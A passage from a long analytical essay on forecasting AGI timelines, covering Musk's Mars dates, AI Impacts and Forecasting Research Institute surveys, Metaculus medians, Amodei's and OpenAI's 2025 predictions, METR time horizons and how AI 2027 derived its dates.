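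The usual remedy is to base the forecast on how earlier forecasts turned out, rather than on the plan. If Musk's earlier dates need about twice as long as he allowed, five to seven years becomes 10 to 14, or 2036 to 2040, which is very close to Isaacman's estimate. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the factor of two is right only if Musk is right about 2032. If 2032 is also too early, the factor is larger.

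### Whether ambitious dates speed up the work

Musk's defenders can argue that his dates speed up the work even when he misses them, because engineers who are given six years work faster than engineers who are given fifteen, and may finish in ten.

Apollo is the best evidence that setting a date can work. In 1961, before any American had orbited the Earth, President Kennedy set a deadline of the end of the decade for landing people on the Moon, and NASA met it. But Congress gave NASA more than 4% of all federal spending in the mid-1960s, a share the agency has never come close to since.

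SpaceX's record also gives the argument some support. In December 2015 it became the first company to land a booster upright after an orbital launch, and in 2025 its Falcon 9 completed 165 orbital launches. Blue Origin is two years older and has usually been more cautious about dates. It landed a booster a month before SpaceX, but from a smaller rocket that couldn't reach orbit, and it didn't launch a rocket to orbit until 2025. Comparing two companies can't establish much, because they also differed in their customers, designs and management.

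SpaceX has made its best progress on reusing rockets and launching satellites, which bring in money whether or not anyone goes to Mars. It has made less progress on the things that only Mars requires, and in 2017 it dropped its plan to land an uncrewed capsule there. This suggests that the Mars dates were not driving the work. Musk's ambition may well have led SpaceX to build a rocket as large as Starship, but it is harder to see what setting specific years added.

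Even if the dates speed up SpaceX's engineers, they can mislead people outside the company. A manager may reasonably set a target that the team has a one-in-ten chance of meeting, but an outsider who takes it for a forecast will plan badly. When NASA chose Starship in 2021, NASA's official goal was to land astronauts on the Moon in 2024. NASA was training crews, ordering spacesuits and building the rest of the mission around a lander that had yet to refuel in orbit five years later.

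## Surveys of AI researchers and trained forecasters

Public forecasts like those of Hassabis, Kurzweil and Musk come mostly from people who expect a breakthrough soon. Surveys reduce this bias because thousands of researchers answer the same question, and most of them would never publish a forecast. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts. In results published in September 2026, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to outperform people at every task by 2042. They gave the same chance that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2098, although the two events ought to be almost the same.

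### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace has led the survey four times. For the first round, in 2016, her team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 answered, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). By 2023 the team was writing to about 20,000 people who had published in any of six conferences and journals. For the latest round, in December 2024, it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The team analysed 1,580 of these after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

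The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical work, so the standard is broader than Hassabis's definition of AGI. Respondents estimate when such machines will be feasible, whether or not anyone uses them, assuming that nothing seriously disrupts scientific research in the meantime.

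Other respondents, chosen at random, answer a question about the "full automation of labour", the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year, every task | 50% year, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | – | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
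| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between 2016 and 2024, researchers' expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. If they had kept to their original forecast of 2061, it would have fallen only to 37. So these forecasts don't fit the old saying that AI is always 20 years away.

Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The survey also grew from two publication venues to six in that time, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers, so the expansion doesn't explain the shift. The 2042 figure is somewhat dated, because the answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them.

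### How thousands of answers become one year

Each respondent gives three pairs of numbers, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The researchers fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to the three points. This gives every respondent a probability for every year. They then average the curves:

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] ÷ *n*

Here *F*₁(*t*) is the first respondent's probability that the machines will be feasible by year *t*, and *n* is the number of respondents. The headline figure is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

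The year in which the average probability reaches 50% may be one that hardly any respondent named. If half the respondents are certain that human-level AI will arrive by 2035 and the other half are certain that it won't arrive before 2100, the average is 50% in every year from 2035 to 2100, and readers can learn almost nothing about either group's beliefs from the "50% year". Opinion about occupations is close to being this divided. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and found that for 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%.

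A few respondents give enormous numbers of years, which pull the mean far above the median. When researchers said how long it would be before every occupation had a 50% chance of being automatable, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

Averaging the probabilities avoids that problem but gives a minority with firm views a lot of influence over the later dates. The average curve for occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski used medians instead and combined the two questions into a single forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has little confidence that medians are better than means here, and only moderate confidence in combining the questions, so there is no stronger reason to accept 2073 than 2047.

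The gamma curves also often miss at least one of a respondent's three points, because they have only two adjustable parameters. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that match the answers exactly and found they made little difference to the overall result.

He sensibly recommends reporting two points on the curve instead of one year. The survey known for its 2047 date also gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2031, which is far from the certainty of Fortune's headline but not negligible.

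### Every task or every occupation

An occupation is made up of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, plans and performs operations, and explains the results. If machines can do every task in a job better and more cheaply than a person, they can do the job. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in all four surveys it was more than 50 years later.

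Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent was necessarily inconsistent. But the groups were random and should have held about the same opinions on average, so most of the gap must come from the questions themselves.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the gap between the answers about tasks and occupations is so large. They point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents also had to give dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just looked for the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs.

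People may also read "every task" as "nearly every task", which could make their forecasts much earlier. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of current human tasks within 25 years, and a 50% chance that it could automate 99% of them within 50 years.

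Grace and colleagues made a third estimate by asking researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and assuming that progress would continue at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from the question about tasks than to the 93 years from the question about occupations. This gives some support to the earlier date, although progress may get harder.

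Adamczewski found that the survey's result for tasks, 2047, has been reported far more widely than its result for occupations, 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, mentions the gap between the two dates, but it describes high-level machine intelligence as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower standard than the survey's. A long gap would make sense if researchers had been asked about most professions in one question and all of them in the other.

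### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. It asks half the respondents how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines able to do every task, and asks the other half how likely such machines are by each of a set of years. Both formats are meant to produce the same curve, but in 2023 the 50% date was 17 years away for respondents who named years and 34 years away for those who named probabilities.

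The median answers that Adamczewski reports show what happened:

| Asked: "How many years until the chance is …?" | Median answer | Asked: "How likely is it within …?" | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

If the chance reaches 50% in 20 years, the answer to "how likely is it within 20 years?" should also be 50%, but the median answer was 30%.

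Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to whatever number one starts from, may explain part of this. Someone asked to name a year may start from the present and stop at the first date that seems reasonable. Someone who sees "10 years" may start by thinking that is too soon, then raise the probability too slowly for the later years. The choice of 10, 20 and 40 years also suggests what range the questioner considers normal.

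Many respondents probably had no date in mind before they took the survey. The medians in the first half of the table are all round numbers, and the middle one is 20 years, a stock answer to this kind of question.

AI Impacts combines the two forms of the question, which give dates of about 2040 and 2057, into the published date of 2047. The dates depend heavily on the wording, but this matters much less when comparing surveys, because the questions have barely changed. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years, which is good evidence that researchers moved their dates earlier.

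### Who answers

AI Impacts received responses from 15% of the people it contacted for its survey in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. If people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to respond, the surveys will report earlier dates than the whole group would have given.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes several precautions, including a 2023 invitation that gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and a $50 payment to each respondent. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which means few people left when they saw what the survey was about. The response rate was well above the 4% for another recent survey of AI researchers with similar recruitment.

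The team also looked up details of people who hadn't answered. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of it. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others did, so correcting for their group's lower response rate would make the forecast date slightly earlier. But the team couldn't check whether the people who didn't answer held different opinions from those who did.

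In the comments under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated how much response bias could affect the survey's results on risk. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, only about 20% of all researchers would see a substantial risk of disaster, compared with 40% of respondents.

The same reasoning applies to dates. Suppose half the respondents gave an 80% chance by 2047 and the other half gave 20%, for an average of 50%. If the first group was three times as likely to respond, it made up only a quarter of the people invited, and the average for everyone invited would be 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%. Even this threefold difference, which is larger than any AI Impacts found between the groups it could compare, would lower the average by only 15 percentage points.

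The choice of whom to invite to a survey can affect its results more than who replies. An influential 2012–13 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had 170 respondents. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 72 of them came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose members were also the most enthusiastic about taking part. Only 29 were among the 100 most cited AI researchers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, and were more certain of them, than people at the two general conferences.

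The AI Impacts survey may have the opposite problem. Its organisers think it under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its names. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from such companies and from universities, in which the academics were more sceptical that AI would lead to explosive growth. Including more company staff would therefore probably make the survey's forecast dates earlier. It's less clear that the dates would be more accurate, since company researchers see new systems first but also share some of their employers' reasons for optimism.

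A small poll from October 2026 gave much earlier dates. The technology news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% said it already had, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. In all, 66% thought AGI had arrived or would do so within five years. But 52% of all respondents said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. These two figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% of respondents held both views. They may expect the breakthrough very soon, or they may not have compared their answers.

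### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who earned that title by making unusually accurate forecasts about world politics. A sample of the American public answers the same questions.

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens,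 the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

These years are conditional forecasts, so the overall chances are lower. The experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and about a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, roughly seven years after the conditional median of 2050. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the medians of two separate questions.

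The institute's date is later than the one from AI Impacts, although its standard is easier to meet in some ways. AI Impacts asks about every task, including physical ones such as surgery and folding laundry, and requires the machines to be cheaper than people. The institute leaves out physical work, allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks and accepts a higher cost. Its standard is harder in other ways, since the AI has to beat very good professionals, be on sale and convince most of the panel. These differences probably don't fully explain why a panel with more recent information gave a later date. The panel's mix of professions and the wording of the question may explain at least as much.

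Using the panel's agreement as the resolution rule avoids an argument over a particular test, but it also means that people are forecasting one another's opinions. Sceptics could delay agreement until long after the technology existed, as Legg predicted they would.

The panel's first survey asked what share of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. Someone who answers 20% for the fastest scenario is predicting that a fifth of the panel will choose it, not that it has a 20% chance of happening. This kind of question has already caused confusion, and the institute revised its report after readers objected to how it had presented the results, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

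### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and revise their forecast at any time, so the site's median forecasts show how opinion changes from month to month. Its best-known question on the subject, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to pass several tests. One is a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, according to a copy of the question on Manifold, a prediction market. A second Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, has easier tests.

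| Date | Median for general AI | Median for weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | December 2026 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | – |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | – |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | – |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | August 2028 |

Metaculus forecasters put general AI about five years away in February 2025 and about six years away in July 2026, the date of the latest figures in the site's list of AGI questions. They put weakly general AI two years away in both December 2024 and July 2026. Over roughly the same period, AI systems improved a great deal, and Hassabis moved his own forecast several years closer.

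Some of the change may have come from new forecasters, who may have been more sceptical. The number of forecasters on the general AI question rose from 1,499 in February 2025 to 1,741 that August. Forecasters may also have decided that a capable system could exist for some time before anyone ran the required tests.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) plots the dates that well-known individuals have given for AGI, and shows that most moved theirs earlier in 2023 and 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*, then moved theirs later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The Metaculus median also moved later in 2025, but had not moved back by July 2026.

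These shifts are small compared with the uncertainty. In August 2025, the Metaculus forecast had a median of July 2032, with a 25% chance that general AI would arrive before the end of November 2027 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after December 2041.

### Signs that the experts are too slow

Simon's and Minsky's early predictions were decades too optimistic, but some recent expert forecasts have underestimated progress. The clearest example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, which asked about the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to complete it.

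When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the superforecasters said 3.5 and the public said 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's year-end forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

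The same experts gave AI a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. The record was about three hours and would have to grow by a factor of 2.6 to reach eight. A single new model had just doubled it, so progress would have to slow sharply for the experts' date to be right.

One survey question about one measure isn't much evidence, especially since progress on it jumps when companies release new models. AI has also improved unusually fast at software, so experts could underestimate its progress in programming and still be right about other kinds of work.

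A stronger test may come from mathematics. In 2025 the institute's panel estimated how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. If mathematicians confirm the result OpenAI has claimed on the Navier–Stokes problem, AI will have solved one about 14 years before the deadline. The 30% forecasts would get a Brier score of 0.49, compared with 0.04 for the 81% forecasts.

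The AI Impacts surveys also suggest that researchers have underestimated the pace of progress, because the date for every task has moved earlier three times in a row, as Hassabis's did in 2026. But there was no such pattern before 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks in the 2016 survey with those in later surveys, and found that the expected dates had also moved later for 15 of them. Researchers may have been too optimistic about many tasks in 2016, and then too slow to revise their forecasts when language models began to improve quickly.

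### Whether building AI helps people to date it

AI researchers know what today's systems get wrong and what their colleagues will try next, which should help them forecast the coming year. To forecast AGI, they must also judge how many unsolved problems remain, how hard those problems are and how long investors will keep funding the work. Researchers have had no practice at this, because so far they can check only those forecasts of AGI's arrival whose deadlines have passed. Grace and colleagues similarly describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting it.

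Superforecasters, by contrast, have a record of accurate forecasts, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that they stay accurate from one year to the next. But they earned that record mostly on political questions that resolved fairly soon, and nobody has shown that their skill extends to forecasting technology decades ahead. On 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, the community forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, had an average Brier score of 0.207, modestly better than the 0.25 baseline.

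In the 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters gave almost the same dates for AGI and almost the same forecast for METR's measure. They differed on the eight-hour tasks, where the superforecasters expected faster progress. This suggests that building AI doesn't give people a large advantage in forecasting it, since the two groups would then probably disagree more. Their agreement doesn't show that either group is right, because both read the same news and can see each other's published forecasts.

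AI researchers disagree widely with one another. Adamczewski found that a quarter of the researchers surveyed put the probability of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. All of them had published in leading AI venues within the previous year or so. Whatever happens by 2048, many well-qualified people will have been confidently wrong or badly unsure about it, and their qualifications can't be used to predict which ones.

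## Forecasts made in 2025 that have since come due

Most dates that researchers give in surveys are too far ahead to check, but some people who build AI made forecasts in 2025 with much closer deadlines. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the first three in the table below on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Sam Altman announced the fourth that October as a goal for OpenAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025).

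| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be writing "90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Over 80% at one company in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | As above | Anthropic |
| Models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners" in many fields (70–80% confident) | March 2027 to March 2029 | Open | – |
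| An "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Announced as met on 6 September 2026 | OpenAI |

### The share of code that AI writes

Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the company's code in May 2026, eight months after that deadline. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025.

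The 80% covers only lines that engineers merged into Anthropic's codebase and that the company's records attribute to Claude. The records miss some of Claude's work, and other software generated part of the remainder, so people wrote less than a fifth by hand. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. The forecast has come true at Anthropic by that looser count, though the company doesn't say when, but apparently had not by the stricter count as of May 2026.

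But Amodei said "the code", which most listeners would take to mean code in general, and the evidence for the whole industry is much thinner. According to an Anthropic study of coding sessions, the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing software, with any activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, so it must have been below 50% then. That is hard to reconcile with AI writing 90% of all code by September 2025, although people can use AI to write code without an agent, and a few busy projects may contain most of the code.

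The forecast may have become more accurate since then. Programmers and their tools saved about a billion changes to GitHub in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were saving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. If people were making no more changes than before, AI would account for about 93% of the total. But this figure doesn't show what share of code AI writes, because a change can be one line or ten thousand, and agents tend to save their work often.

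A forecast that comes true after its deadline can be called late or wrong, depending on what its audience wanted it for. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, predicted in 2023 that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. After a year it marked the prediction a miss, because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast," although the prediction later came true.

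As with Kurzweil's late predictions, counting a late forecast as wrong is right for anyone who planned around the date, but too strict a test of whether Amodei understood the technology. The share of Anthropic's code written by Claude rose from a few per cent to over 80% in about 15 months, which few people outside the AI companies expected. But even Mullins's rule for scoring old forecasts, which allows some lateness, would have given a six-month forecast less than two extra months.

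Amodei said that AI "may" write essentially all code within a year but gave no probability, so this forecast can't be scored. His prediction that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether a design was secure has held up well. Anthropic reports that its engineers now mostly supply the goal and leave the method to Claude, which is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

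An AI that writes 80% of the code does less than 80% of the work, because engineers do more than write code. If writing code takes up half of an engineer's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the other half remains, so the whole job goes at most twice as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, because people can't review code as fast as Claude produces it.

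Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, 130 of its research staff estimated how much more they produced with its newest model than they would with no AI, and the median answer was about four times. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, found that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In its controlled experiment with early-2025 coding tools, experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI.

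### Nobel-level AI by 2027

Amodei's larger forecast was that within two, three or "maybe four" years, models would match Nobel laureates across many fields and do any work a person can do remotely on a computer. Few heads of AI companies give a probability, but he put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent. If that confidence covers the full four years, the forecast will have a Brier score of 0.04 to 0.09 if such models exist by March 2029, and 0.49 to 0.64 if they don't.

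Amodei's company, Anthropic, gave an earlier date, predicting that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at about 6%. Its author, who works on AI safety, first had to define the prediction precisely enough to be proved false. He gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had also made intermediate ones, which would show much sooner whether its reasoning was sound. Amodei's forecast about code comes closest to an intermediate prediction, but it did not come true on time.

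The forecast for early 2027 has not come due, but Anthropic has published evidence of how far its models were from meeting it in April 2026. Its researchers found 129 moments when a colleague had taken a wrong turn in a real project. They showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which was also shown how the project turned out, judged the suggestion better than what the colleague did 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the person had made a good choice, it judged Claude's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. Models have improved since, but a model that rarely suggests a better next step than a good researcher is some way short of the best scientists in the world.

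On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei looked back over three years and said progress had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin matters more for his forecast of two to four years than it would for a twenty-year forecast. With two years added on each side, the range would run from the month he made the forecast to March 2031.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

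Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said on a livestream that the company expected AI to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. Altman repeated the dates in a post but didn't say what he meant by an intern. He also warned, "We may totally fail at this goal."

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced success in building an AI research intern, "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines a research intern as an AI system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. Altman's post had also mentioned hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, but the announcement doesn't give a number.

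The system still needs a lot of help. In the six months to July 2026, the agents successfully completed tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, but a person had to step in at least once in more than half of them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Four to eight hours is also shorter than the "few days" in the definition. But the definition allows for human direction, and real interns need help too, so the need for help doesn't mean OpenAI missed its goal.

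By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The typical researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced.

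OpenAI's claim is plausible, because its rival Anthropic has described something similar. In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude agents worked on how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

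The goal should probably be counted as met, though no outsider has checked. Like NASA's forecasts of its own projects, it is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than a prediction about something the forecaster doesn't control.

### METR's time horizons

Many recent forecasts extend a curve that METR publishes. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

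chance of success on a task of length *t* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The number *h* is the model's time horizon. When a task takes a person exactly that long, *t*/*h* is 1 and the model has a 50% chance of success. *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours, though it may finish much sooner than a person would.

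Anthropic says the horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. It gives three of its own models as examples, with horizons of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. The horizon doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second, so the examples don't show that growth is accelerating, but three models are too few to show that it is slowing.

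If the horizon was 12 hours at the start of March 2026 and doubles every *d* months, it will be 12 × 2^(*m*/*d*) hours after *m* months. The table counts 40 working hours in a week, 167 in a month and 2,000 in a year.

| Horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working week | End of September 2026 | March 2027 |
| One working month | June 2027 | May 2028 |
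| One working year | August 2028 | June 2030 |
| Reached by the end of 2030 | About 140 working years | About 1.9 working years |

The two rates give dates about five months apart for a horizon of one working week, but the horizons they give for the end of 2030 differ by a factor of more than 70. Both rates come from the same series of measurements and differ mainly in the years they cover. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, calls a straight line on a graph "a great place for a forecast to start", but such a line can't show how long the trend will continue.

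METR's current tasks are too short to check the next part of the curve. When it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it could say only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter tasks and longer ones that the model often fails. It doesn't have many tasks longer than 16 hours, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts can change the estimate a lot. Anthropic expected models to handle tasks lasting days in 2026, and METR would need longer tasks to confirm that.

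A 50% success rate is also far below what most employers would call reliable. An early version of Mythos had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about three hours at 80%. If the fitted curve also holds for very easy tasks, the model's horizon at 99% would be about four minutes or less, though this is a rough extrapolation.

Low reliability matters less when someone can tell that the AI has failed. If tests can show whether a program works, a 50% success rate is very useful, because two independent attempts give a 75% chance that at least one works. If nobody notices the failures, five such tasks in a row have only a 3% chance of all being right. The trend has been about the same at an 80% success rate as at 50%, so low reliability delays the dates in the table by a fairly constant amount.

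### How *AI 2027* arrived at its dates

The most detailed forecast built on METR's curve is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues whose later chapters extend into space. The scenario has AI becoming a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and automating AI research over the rest of the year. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said that the overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also said that such a detailed story is less likely to be true than a vague one, but gives people specific claims to argue about.

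*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the calculations behind the coding date. It defines a superhuman coder as an AI that does any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, where the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers.

Their simpler method extends METR's curve. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and then had to guess what horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's central guess was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years.

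They also had to decide whether doublings would speed up. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Their argument was that for people, the step from a one-month task to a two-month task seems smaller than the step from one day to two. They weren't sure that this would apply to AI. The effect on the date is large:

| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
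|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Late 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

These dates leave out some smaller adjustments and the speed-up from AI helping with AI research, which would bring them forward. In the right-hand column, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, so even an infinite number of doublings takes only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, so it hardly matters whether a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten years or 1,200. The forecast then depends mostly on the assumption that doublings get faster, and very little on METR's data.

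Their second method starts from 2026, when they expected AI to reach the top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for everything the test leaves out, such as working in a huge codebase or without clear feedback. Many of these additions are guesses. Lifland allowed six months for AI to learn to work without feedback, but thought it could take anywhere from less than one month to 45 months.

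In December 2025 they disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way. In one example, the code multiplied the speed of progress by 3.06 instead of 1.87. The bug moved the model's median date by about nine months. Lifland had already changed other parts of the model in May 2025 after criticism, which moved his simpler method's median from 2027 to 2029.

Readers of the scenario could easily miss how uncertain its forecasts were. After allowing for factors outside the models, Lifland gave a median date of 2030 for a superhuman coder, and Jurkovic gave 2028. Three professional forecasters they consulted gave 2033. In the models, 2027 was one of the most likely single years for a superhuman coder to arrive, which is a much weaker claim than a 50% chance by 2027.

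### How far reality has kept up

Unusually, *AI 2027* continues to be graded by its own authors. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual and predicted rates of change for each quantity in the scenario. Overall, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

The scenario's least accurate forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs. It predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, against a forecast of $18 billion. Most of the descriptive predictions held up, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. The leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, while the scenario had predicted a lead of three to nine months.

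The 65% is an average across categories, chosen so that computing power didn't dominate. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and a plain average of all 15 gives 75%.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. The increase is hard to interpret because the team had removed some old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had fared badly. The largest numerical error was now in the prediction of how prominent AI would be as a public issue. The scenario also predicted that in mid-2026 China's government would merge the country's AI projects and give priority to acquiring computing power, but the team had seen no sign of this.

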